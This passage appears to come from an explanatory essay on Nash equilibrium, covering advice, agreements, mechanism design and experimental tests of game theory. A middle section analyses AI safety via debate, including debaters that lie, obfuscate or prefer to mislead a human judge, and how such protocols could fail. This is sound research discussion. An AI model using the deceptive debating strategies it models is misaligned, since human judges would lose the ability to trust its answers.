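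Here Row's choice influences Column's action, because Column's program reads Row's program. Hofstadter's players could rely only on their similarity. But Binmore's point also holds, because the players are now choosing programs instead of actions, and cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of this new game.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games, so they have many equilibria, as repeated games do. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, for example. Cooperation that depends on identical text is also fragile. If two people independently write programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, and one of them adds a blank line, both programs defect. Later researchers have designed programs that cooperate after proving that the other program will, or after simulating it, and these programs can tolerate differences in text.

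## The view that equilibrium is a test for advice, agreements and rules

On the most modest of the four views, the proper use of equilibrium is to test proposals. A proposal passes if each player, having heard it and expecting the others to follow it, would have no reason to do anything else. For example, someone who suggests that both players submit the program that cooperates with its own copies does not need to predict what they will do.

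Holt and Roth describe this as an announcement test. Strategies pass if no player would want to reconsider after all the players announced them at once. They apply the idea to an adviser who tells every player what to do. If the advice is not an equilibrium, it is bad for at least one player, who would do better to ignore it while the others follow it. For example, if an adviser tells both players in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, each gets a payoff 2 lower by following the advice than by ignoring it, provided the other follows it.

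Advice can pass this test and still be poor. "Both defect" passes, although both players would gain if both ignored it. "Both hunt hare" passes, even though "both hunt stag" also passes and gives each hunter 4 instead of 3. The test rules out some bad advice but doesn't rank the advice that remains.

The test also assumes that everybody else follows the advice. A hunter who obeys "both hunt stag" gets nothing if the other hunter ignores it. An adviser with a single client cannot control what the other players hear, so the adviser needs a different reason to recommend an equilibrium strategy.

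### Advice to one player

There is such a reason in two-person zero-sum games. In the coin-matching game, showing heads half the time breaks even on average against any opponent. No other strategy guarantees as much, because a player who favours one face loses on average to an opponent who exploits it.

The guarantee also holds when the stakes are asymmetric. For example, Row might win 3 if both show heads, win 1 if both show tails and lose 2 if they differ. If Row shows heads with probability *p*, Row expects 5*p* − 2 against heads and 1 − 3*p* against tails. These are equal at *p* = 3/8, where Row loses 1/8 on average whatever Column does. The game is slightly unfair to Row, and no other strategy guarantees Row a smaller average loss.

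In any zero-sum game between Row and Column, what is best for Column is worst for Row. Column's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to Row's, so if Row keeps to its equilibrium strategy and Column does anything else, Row gets at least its equilibrium payoff. Column's equilibrium strategy also prevents Row from getting more than that payoff, so no other strategy guarantees Row more. A strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff is called a maximin strategy, and in these games the equilibrium strategies and the maximin strategies are the same.

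In other games they can differ. Hare is the maximin strategy in the stag hunt, since it guarantees 3, while hunting stag is part of an equilibrium and guarantees nothing. One might blame this on the game's having several equilibria, but Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1972 that the two kinds of advice can part even when there is only one. Here is a game of the kind they had in mind:

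| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time, and both expect 3. Row's mix keeps Column indifferent, so it depends on Column's payoffs and not on Row's own. It doesn't guarantee Row 3, because Row's average falls to 2 if Column chooses Right. Row's maximin strategy, choosing Top with probability 3/4, guarantees an expected payoff of 3 whether Column chooses Left or Right.

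An adviser with one client seems to have little reason to recommend the equilibrium strategy here, but the maximin strategy fails the announcement test. If Column knows that Row is using it, Column chooses Left, which gives Column 4.5 rather than 2.5, and Row would then do better to choose Bottom and get 6. Column's knowledge doesn't harm Row, since the guarantee still holds, but Row has a reason to abandon the advice once Column's reply is predictable. An adviser has to decide whether the client needs protection from an unknown opponent or a plan that still makes sense when both sides know it.

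### Agreements without enforcement

Players who can talk before the game may agree on what to do. Holt and Roth observe that an agreement no court will enforce can last only if it is an equilibrium, because otherwise someone gains by breaking it. Where there is a court, game theorists can include it in the game. If a court fines each defector 3 in our prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 2 instead of 5, and an agreement to cooperate becomes an equilibrium.

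In 1990 Aumann questioned whether being an equilibrium is enough. His example is a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose the two hunters agree to hunt stag, which is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. A hunter who intends to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag, because the hare hunter then gets 8 rather than 7. Row would therefore make the agreement whatever Row intended to do, so Column learns nothing from it. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only for a hunter who is more than 7/8 sure that the other will hunt stag, and the agreement does not remove any doubts a hunter had before it. Aumann concluded that the agreement "cannot be considered self-enforcing". This argument changed Harsanyi's mind about payoff dominance.

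The objection does not apply to the stag hunt used so far, where a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does and so has nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

The economist Joseph Farrell replied in 1988, before Aumann's paper appeared in print, that the argument is compelling if players choose an action before they choose a message, but much less clear if they speak first. A player who has just said "stag", and expects the other to believe it, does best to hunt stag. In 1996 Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal.

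Two experiments tested this at about the same time. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had 160 people at the University of Manchester play one of two games for ten rounds, each time against a new opponent. In both games, the risky action paid 1,000 points if both players took it and nothing if only one did. The safe action always paid 800 in one game. In the other, it paid 900 if the opponent took the risky action and 700 otherwise, so Aumann's objection applied. In some sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do.

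When the safe action always paid the same, announcements raised the share of pairs reaching the better equilibrium from 2 to 70 per cent, but in Aumann's kind of game the share rose only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. People made much the same announcements in both games, but after both players had announced the risky action, more than 96 per cent took it in the first game and fewer than half in Aumann's kind. In Aumann's kind of game, announcements also led more people to take the risk alone, raising the share of mismatched pairs from 27 to 47 per cent. On these figures, the average payoff there fell slightly, from about 649 points to 638.

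These results favour Aumann, but Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, found almost the opposite in Barcelona. He used Aumann's payoffs, multiplied by ten, and two less risky versions. Only one player in each pair could send a message. When senders wrote the message before choosing an action, 95 per cent of messages promised the risky action. Senders kept 94 per cent of these promises, and receivers trusted 94 per cent of them. Pairs reached the better equilibrium 86 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. When senders chose their action first, a promise led to the better equilibrium only 46 per cent of the time, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages.

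The order of decisions thus mattered as Farrell had expected. The gap between Manchester and Barcelona is harder to explain. In an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, with a constant safe payoff, 53 per cent of pairs reached the better equilibrium with one-way messages and 90 per cent with two-way messages, even though one-way messages might be clearer than simultaneous ones. The safest conclusion is that an agreement on an equilibrium can be fragile when each side has a motive to lie about it, and that how people talk affects how fragile it is.

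Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with one-way messages, a game in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. Senders promised to cooperate 80 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of all choices were to defect, so the promises were almost useless as a guide to what players would do.

With more than two parties, an agreement can also fail because several break it together. Suppose three firms get 4 each under an agreement. A firm that breaks it alone gets 3, but any two that break it together get 5 each, and neither would then gain by returning. The agreement is an equilibrium, since the definition considers only departures by one firm at a time, but it may not last long if the firms can talk in pairs. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a stricter test, under which an agreement must also resist joint departures that would themselves hold. Because of that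 last condition, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes the test. Both players would gain if both cooperated, but each would then go back to defecting.

### Choosing the rules

A court's fine turns cooperation into an equilibrium by changing the game. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, does this systematically. The designer chooses a goal and then looks for rules whose equilibrium meets it. An equilibrium that meets the goal does not show that the goal is a good one.

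The economist William Vickrey gave a famous example in 1961. A seller wants an object to go to whoever values it most, but doesn't know who that is. Under Vickrey's rule, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 10 to you. Bidding more than 10 makes a difference only if the best rival bid is between 10 and your bid, and then you pay more than the object is worth to you. Bidding less makes a difference only if the best rival bid is between your bid and 10, and then you lose an object you could have bought for less than it is worth to you. Bidding 10 is therefore best whatever the others do, and if everyone bids what the object is worth to them, it goes to the person who values it most.

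Some labour markets needed new rules because employers kept trying to hire before their rivals. American hospitals in the 1940s and British hospitals in the 1960s were hiring medical students well over a year before graduation. American students now rank residencies (hospital training posts), hospitals rank the students, and both send their lists to a clearinghouse called the National Resident Matching Program. Holt and Roth report that such clearinghouses tend to succeed if taking part is an equilibrium that leads to a stable matching, in which no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. If a hospital then seeks a private deal with a student it prefers, that student will already have a post they like better.

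In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for finding a stable matching. Each student applies to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of its posts, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A hospital may drop someone it has kept if it prefers a new applicant, and the matching becomes final when the rejections stop. If a student prefers some hospital to their final post, that hospital must have rejected them for people it liked more, so the matching is stable. Students have no reason to misstate their preferences, because a rejection by a popular hospital doesn't hurt their chances at the next one.

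Stability still leaves the designer with a choice. Suppose Ann prefers hospital X and Ben prefers hospital Y, but X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ann. If students apply to hospitals, Ann goes to X and Ben to Y. If hospitals make offers to students, both hospitals get their favourites and both students get their second choices. Both matchings are stable. Under the hospitals' version, Ann could also gain by pretending that Y is unacceptable. Y would then make its offer to Ben, who would leave X for it, and X would turn to Ann. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the American procedure in the 1990s around the students' applications, and students can now safely report their true preferences. (Couples who want posts near each other complicate the procedure, and with them a stable matching may not exist.)

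The match still fills most American residencies. It shows how limited a designer's goal can be, since stability has nothing to do with how much residents earn. In 2002 a group of doctors sued, claiming the match held down their pay, and in 2004 Congress passed a law that protected the match.

Federal judges in the United States tried a milder remedy for the same problem. They had been competing for law clerks by hiring ever earlier, until they were making offers two years ahead based on first-year grades. The appellate judges then agreed to a year-long moratorium that ended the day after Labor Day 2003, after which they would hire only third-year students. Holt and Roth predicted in 2004 that this would not be enough. A judge could still get the first pick by hiring before the others, and any who waited while others hired early would still find the best students gone. A moratorium, like a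 voluntary pause in AI development, does not change the incentive to move early.

They were right. In 2007 Roth and three co-authors reported that many judges were interviewing students and making offers before the agreed dates. In January 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington announced that its judges would no longer follow the plan, and the plan collapsed later that year. Judges began another plan in 2019, with hiring to start in June after the students' second year, but it is also voluntary, and they have not adopted a clearinghouse.

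### Bad equilibria under good rules

Rules that have a good equilibrium may also have bad ones. Suppose two people bid in Vickrey's auction, and the object is worth 10 to the first and 4 to the second. If the second bids 20 and the first bids 0, the second wins and pays nothing. The first could win only by bidding more than 20, and would then pay 20 for something worth 10. Neither can gain by changing only their own bid, so this is an equilibrium, even though the object goes to the person who values it less.

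Vickrey's defenders can fairly reply that people are unlikely to end up in that equilibrium, because an honest bid would never leave the first bidder worse off and would sometimes leave them better off. Many rules lack this safeguard. Economists therefore distinguish rules that have at least one good equilibrium from rules that achieve "full implementation", meaning that all their equilibria are good.

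The biblical story of Solomon shows why full implementation can be impossible. Two women claim the same child, and Solomon wants to give it to its mother. The mother would rather the other woman have the child than see it die, but the impostor would rather it die. Suppose Solomon finds rules that give the child to Anna in equilibrium when Anna is the mother. Now suppose Bess is the mother and the women use the same strategies. Anna still gets what she wants most. Bess liked this result least when she was the impostor, but as the mother she likes the child's death even less. Neither woman has a new reason to change her strategy, so the strategies are still an equilibrium, and they give the child to Anna, the impostor.

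Eric Maskin generalised this reasoning in 1977. Suppose a goal selects an outcome in one situation, and in a second situation that outcome has not fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. The goal must then select it in the second situation too, or no rules can fully implement the goal. Maskin showed that with three or more players, this condition is also sufficient if the goal gives no single player a veto. Later economists solved Solomon's problem by adding payments and having the women move in turn, but their solutions need stronger assumptions about how the women reason about each other.

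The revelation principle, a well-known result in mechanism design, can obscure the problem. If some rules achieve a result in equilibrium, then so do rules that ask players to report what they know and make honesty an equilibrium. The new rules carry out each player's old strategy for them, so lying is no more profitable than departing from the old strategy was. This makes it easier to work out which results are achievable, but the new rules may also have dishonest equilibria. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the principle to AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. The extension relies on agents being able to conceal an ability but not fake one.

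### Debate as a designed game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a designed game of this sort for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who was more truthful and useful, and each agent is trained to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would be honest in every Nash equilibrium, and that training could find an approximate equilibrium. Both hopes depend on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

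They give the example of counting the primes below 100, of which there are 25. Suppose Alice says there are 26 and has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If she correctly says 15 for the numbers below 50, she must say 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split her count for that half in the same way. After at most seven divisions, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. For a range of a billion numbers, thirty divisions are enough. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the judge could settle only questions whose answers come with an easily checked proof.

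For a designer to rely on such a game, an honest equilibrium must exist and any other equilibria must also give correct answers. Training must reach one of these equilibria, and the answers must stay correct even if the debaters play imperfectly or could gain by acting together. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state most of these requirements in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs needs evidence that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, that the system makes few mistakes in every such equilibrium, that the error rate stays low after training, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

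Having several equilibria is less of a problem in a zero-sum game, because a debater's payoff is the same in all of them. But the payoff is the chance of winning, so the answers can still be better in one equilibrium than in another. If the judge could not tell truth from falsehood and tossed a coin, it would be an equilibrium for both debaters to be honest, and also for both to be dishonest.

### Debaters with limited computing power

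The 2018 theorem assumes debaters who can compute anything. Without that assumption, refuting a false claim can be much harder than making one. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose one debater claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor in any of a thousand ranges. At least one of the thousand statements is false, and both debaters may know this, but neither can tell which one. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

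*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which loses the advantage of focusing on one disputed point.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that advantage by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward that grows with the size of his error. At the last step, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. If one of ten parts is false and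 neither Alice nor Bob can tell which, Bob can give each part a 0.9 probability of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only 0.1 and Alice gains very little. If she divides that part in the same way again, his error falls to about 0.01.

The protocol works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on small changes in the probabilities of their parts. A claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable if two thirds of them do, but a long proof is unstable if one wrong step would make it fail. Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when it is correct. This makes the protocol less useful but does not lead it to accept false claims.

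Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly, which is the standard of full implementation. They prove this for Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays a best reply. Three researchers found and fixed an error in the original proof's definition of stability, and became co-authors of the revised version of July 2026.

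The theorem allows for approximate equilibria, but the margin can be tiny. Let *ρ* measure how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts (it is 4 in the drug example), and let *d* be the depth of the debate. The theorem guarantees that Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of questions, provided that neither player can gain as much as *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) by switching strategy. For 95 per cent accuracy with *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, this limit is about 0.00004, in a game whose final round is worth at most 1. Training that stops slightly short of equilibrium may therefore fall outside the guarantee.

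*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger result for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice says which parts of her argument are true, and Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks one part to debate further. Suppose she claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in fact only a minority (at most 49) do. At least 17 of her 66 claims are then false, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding a false one if he picks at random. If she had claimed only 50, a single false claim could reverse the majority and Bob might have to check them all to find it, so the rules do not let her rely on such a narrow margin.

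With *ρ* = 4 and three levels of argument, Bob catches a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average, and has about a 99 per cent chance of catching it in 300 debates. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ statements, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

The main gain for a designer is that an honest debater's success no longer depends on what the other debater does. An honest Alice with a true claim can win against any Bob, and an honest Bob can, with very high probability, defeat any Alice whose claim is false. This guarantee also holds for each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. The honest strategy is closer to the honest bid in Vickrey's auction than to an ordinary equilibrium strategy, because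 neither debater has to guess what the other is thinking. But both protocols assume that people judge the final, simplest claims correctly.

### Learning from the judge

A winning honest strategy is of little use if debaters don't learn it in training. Average play in a zero-sum game can approach equilibrium under no-regret learning, but debaters also have to discover how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who know only a set of possible judges, one of which is the real one, and who see one verdict after each debate. In some of these problems, debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to learn them do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition is meant to keep debaters honest, but it can also deprive them of the verdicts they would learn most from.

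Errors by the judge can also greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which a learner makes only *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, a few wrong labels need not do lasting damage, because the learner's error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong labels. The debate result is a worst case, and typical problems may be less sensitive to wrong verdicts, but it gives reason to doubt that occasional human errors will average out.

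### What the debaters want

In a two-person zero-sum game, the debaters cannot both gain by acting together, because whatever one wins the other loses. Irving and colleagues note that this remains true over many debates in a row. But it depends on the debaters caring only about winning. If they also care about what the judge believes, their payoffs no longer sum to zero, and the results for zero-sum games no longer apply.

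*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows how sensitive the equilibrium can then be. In its model, several agents know which of two answers is correct. They commit to an answer in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and then argue for it. A human picks the answer with more supporters. If the numbers are equal, the human picks the correct answer, because it is slightly easier to argue for. The human then selects one agent at random from the winning side. Each agent mainly wants to be selected, but would slightly prefer the human to be wrong.

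With two agents, the correct answer wins a tie. If the first agent gives the wrong answer, the second wins outright by giving the correct one, so the first gives the correct answer and the second does the same. With three agents, the last one decides the result whenever the first two disagree, and it picks the wrong answer because it prefers the human to be mistaken. The second agent foresees this and gives the wrong answer whatever the first has done, so the first does best to give it too, and all three are wrong. Sornwanee proves that the pattern continues, with all the agents right if their number is even and wrong if it is odd. If the agents slightly prefer the human to be right, but the correct answer is harder to argue for, the pattern reverses.

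The model is highly simplified, and the result requires every agent to reason perfectly about all those who come after it. But the result holds however slightly the agents dislike correct answers, and if a designer had tested the rules with two agents, adding a third would reverse the outcome.

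## How well equilibrium predicts what people do

Each of the four views gives a reason to take equilibrium seriously, but only observation can show how often people reach it. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports that Dresher and Flood ran the first test at RAND on the day they heard about Nash's proof, because they doubted that people would behave as he predicted.

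They had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives the payoffs, which were in cents:

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

If both had defected in every round, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. Instead, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. In a second-hand account that Econlib (2013) reprinted, Williams was the first to try cooperating, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

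In a note that Flood printed with the results, Nash replied that "the experiment really amounts to having the players play one large multi-move game". A strategy in that larger game is a rule for responding to everything the other player has done. Defecting throughout is still the only equilibrium outcome, since both players know which round is the last. But Nash added that two players who both use what is now called grim trigger are very nearly in equilibrium. With these payoffs, Alchian could gain at most half a cent, out of 50, by departing from that strategy, and Williams at most one cent, out of 100. Gains that small are unlikely to reliably determine what people do.

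Later experiments support Nash's objection. *A Continuous Dilemma* found that cooperation was close to zero when people played a prisoner's dilemma once. When they could change their actions at any moment during 60 seconds, they typically both cooperated about 90 per cent of the time. Dividing the minute into eight rounds produced less than half as much cooperation, but cooperation rose as the rounds got shorter. The usual argument from the last round predicts defection however many rounds there are, so equilibrium predicted behaviour well in the single round but poorly in the other versions. However, Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found little cooperation in other repeated experiments of the time and attributed the disagreement to differences in experimental technique.

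### The traveller's dilemma

Nash's objection doesn't apply to a game played only once. Goeree and Holt had students at the University of Virginia play ten kinds of game for money, each in two versions. People behaved much as equilibrium predicted in one version, which they called a treasure, but changing the payoffs in the other produced a large gap between prediction and behaviour.

One of these games was the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline has lost two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller separately to claim a whole number from 180 to 300. It pays both the lower claim. If the claims differ, it also takes an amount *R* from the traveller who claimed more and gives it to the one who claimed less. For example, claims of 210 and 250 yield 210 + *R* and 210 − *R*.

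If *R* is more than 1, the best reply to any claim above 180 is to claim one less, so no belief about the other traveller justifies claiming 300. Once 300 is ruled out for both travellers, no belief justifies claiming 299, and the same reasoning rules out every other claim above 180. Claiming 180 is therefore the only rationalizable choice, and hence the only equilibrium, whether *R* is 2 or 200.

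Fifty students each made one claim, in cents, with a penalty of *R* = 180 and another with *R* = 5. With the high penalty, close to 80 per cent claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With the low penalty, roughly the same share claimed 300, and the average was 280. Most people moved from one end of the range to the other, even though the change in *R* did not affect the equilibrium.

A mistake costs much more under the high penalty than under the low one. Someone who claims 300 against a claim of 180 gets nothing when *R* is 180. When *R* is 5, they get 175, only 5 less than if they had claimed 180. The equilibrium claim would also have been poor advice in the low-penalty game, because it can never earn more than 185. If 80 per cent of the others claim 300, a student who does the same earns at least 275 on average.

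The effect persisted with practice. When people played repeatedly with random partners and could claim from 80 to 200, the average claim with *R* = 5 rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, moving away from the equilibrium of 80. With *R* = 50 and *R* = 80, the averages in the last three rounds were 85 and 81 respectively.

Goeree and Holt found a similar reversal in the coin-matching game. Row earned 80 cents if the choices matched and 40 if they did not, and Column earned the opposite. Both players split almost evenly between their two actions, as predicted. The experimenters then raised Row's payoff for one of the matches, Top and Left, from 80 to 320 cents. Row's equilibrium mix depends only on Column's payoffs, which had not changed, so Row should still have chosen Top half the time, but 96 per cent of Row players chose it. Column players chose Left 16 per cent of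 the time, close to the predicted 12.5.

Goeree and Holt found that equilibrium can fail in a simple game with only one equilibrium. Their results do not measure how often it fails in general, because they picked games to display both successes and failures.

### Guessing what others will guess

In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel published experiments with a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7. If everybody realises this and stays below 66.7, two thirds of the average cannot exceed 44.4, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

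In the first round the average choice was about 37, and many choices were close to 33 or 22. People may have reached those two numbers by thinking about what others would choose. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, and so chooses 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 chooses 22. Choices fell in later rounds as people saw the results, but had not reached 0 by the fourth and last round.

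The *Financial Times* ran the same contest for its readers in 1997, and the winning number was 13. A reader who worked out the equilibrium and submitted 0 would have lost to someone who thought more carefully about what other readers would submit.

### Errors and limited reasoning

Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose best replies and that they correctly predict what the others will do. Two well-known alternatives each relax one of these assumptions.

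Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey relaxed the first in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium. Players in this model make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If *uᵢ*(*a*) is player *i*'s expected payoff from action *a*, the player chooses it with probability

*σᵢ*(*a*) = exp[*λuᵢ*(*a*)] / Σ exp[*λuᵢ*(*b*)],

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions *b*. The number *λ* measures how sensitive players are to differences in payoff. At *λ* = 0 they choose at random, and as *λ* grows they come closer to choosing best replies. Each player's expected payoffs depend on the others' actual probabilities, mistakes included, so expectations are still correct.

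Small mistakes can then have large effects. In the low-penalty traveller's dilemma, a few high claims make claiming 180 less attractive, so others claim more, and high claims become more attractive still. A high penalty makes mistakes too expensive for this process to start. Goeree and Holt report that the model's predictions were close to the claims people made in the last rounds of the repeated version. The model does less well with the coins. It correctly predicts that raising Row's payoff makes Row choose Top more often, but if players care only about expected money, no value of *λ* makes Row choose Top more than about 85 per cent of the time.

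Level-k models relax the assumption about expectations instead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes a best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player makes a best reply to level 1. In Nagel's game, levels 1 and 2 choose 33 and 22. In the coin game with the large prize, level-1 Row players choose Top because it averages 180 cents against a random opponent, while Bottom averages 60. Level-2 Column players expect this and choose Right. Most people in both roles made these choices.

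This model also accounts for most of what happened in the traveller's dilemma. Against an opponent equally likely to make any claim from 180 to 300, raising a claim from *x* to *x* + 1 increases the expected payoff only if *x* is below 300 − 2*R*. A level-1 player therefore claims 290 or 291 when *R* is 5, and 180 when *R* is 180. The most common claim in the low-penalty game was 300, slightly above the prediction, but the model places each group near the correct end of the range with only one step of reasoning.

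In a closely related model, the cognitive hierarchy, players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. Besides the payoff table, any such model needs an assumption about what level-0 players do and an estimate of how many people reason at each level.

### Comparing the predictions

A model with adjustable numbers can fit old data well and still predict badly. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) therefore fitted each model to some games and tested it on others. They pooled ten sets of experiments, covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, and scored each model by the probability it assigned to the choices people made in the test games.

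Wright and Leyton-Brown had to modify equilibrium before they could compare it with the five behavioural models. In 82 per cent of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to some action that at least one person had taken, so the data were impossible by this measure. They therefore added a chance that each player ignores the equilibrium and chooses at random, and the value that fitted best was well over half. Even with this addition, equilibrium did worse than all five behavioural models in eight of the ten data sets. When they picked, after the fact, whichever equilibrium best fitted the test data in each game, it still did significantly worse than the strongest of the five in six data sets.

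That strongest model combines limited reasoning with mistakes that are less likely the more they reduce a player's payoff. It classified about 32 per cent of people as level 0, 42 per cent as level 1 and 26 per cent as level 2. Most earlier researchers had assumed that almost nobody is at level 0, so either many people do not think about their opponents at all or the model counts some other behaviour as random.

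In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed 93,460 choices made by 4,900 participants in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Participants did not learn the results between games. The researchers compared predictions on a scale from random choice, at 0 per cent, to a neural network trained on these choices, at 100 per cent. Equilibrium reached 22 per cent, while a model in which people use one step of reasoning, make mistakes and are averse to risk reached 82 per cent.

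To find out what was missing, Zhu and colleagues let a network adjust parts of the behavioural model to each game. The model covered 96 per cent of the distance when it had two steps of reasoning and noise that varied by game. People's ability to find a best reply varied greatly between games, more than their ability to anticipate the other player. In a follow-up experiment, people took somewhat longer and felt less sure of their choices in the games that this analysis classed as complex, though both correlations were weak (about 0.23).

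Networks may predict well by picking up people's superficial habits, such as a preference for rows with large numbers. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, tested this with a network that cannot reason strategically. It first reduces the two players' payoffs in each cell to a single number, which discards information it would need to predict the opponent's choice and reply to it. Used alone, this network predicted human choices far worse than an unrestricted one. When d'Eon and colleagues added simulated players who reply to its predictions, the difference disappeared. So people do reason about their opponents, and a good model has to include this.

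In at least one recent comparison, equilibrium predicted people's choices better than a cognitive hierarchy model but worse than a language model. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) generated 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500 of them. They predicted the choices with a language model instructed to imitate people at different levels of strategic reasoning. On average, the language model gave the actions people took 1.38 times as much probability as equilibrium did and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. Many of these games had a dominant strategy, which may have helped equilibrium.

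Trained models have the advantage of learning from thousands of human choices, but their accuracy is best established for games like those in the training data. Equilibrium can be calculated from the payoffs alone, which can matter more than a small gain in accuracy to an economist studying a market that does not exist yet.

### Payoffs that the experimenter cannot see

Defenders of equilibrium can reply that many of these experiments tested the wrong game, because an experimenter controls the players' monetary payoffs but not their utilities. People who care about fairness may be playing an equilibrium of the game whose payoffs include that concern.

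The ultimatum game gives good evidence that such preferences exist. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If they refuse, both get nothing. Proposers commonly offer 40 or 50 per cent, and responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent. A responder who refuses has not misjudged what anyone else will do, since the offer has already been made. The natural explanation is that they would rather have nothing than accept an unfair share.

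In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for this. A player's utility is their own money, minus *α* times the amount by which they are behind the other player, or minus *β* times the amount by which they are ahead. Suppose the entries in our prisoner's dilemma are money. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − 5*β*, so cooperating is the better reply if *β* is above 0.4. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector. If both players have a *β* above 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the equilibrium concept alone does not predict which will occur.

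The formula is useful because its predictions can be tested. If people dislike inequality, raising Row's prize in the coin game gives Column another reason to avoid Left, which would leave Column even further behind. To keep Column indifferent, Row would have to choose Top less than half the time. Row players chose it 96 per cent of the time, so allowing for this kind of concern for fairness makes the equilibrium prediction less accurate.

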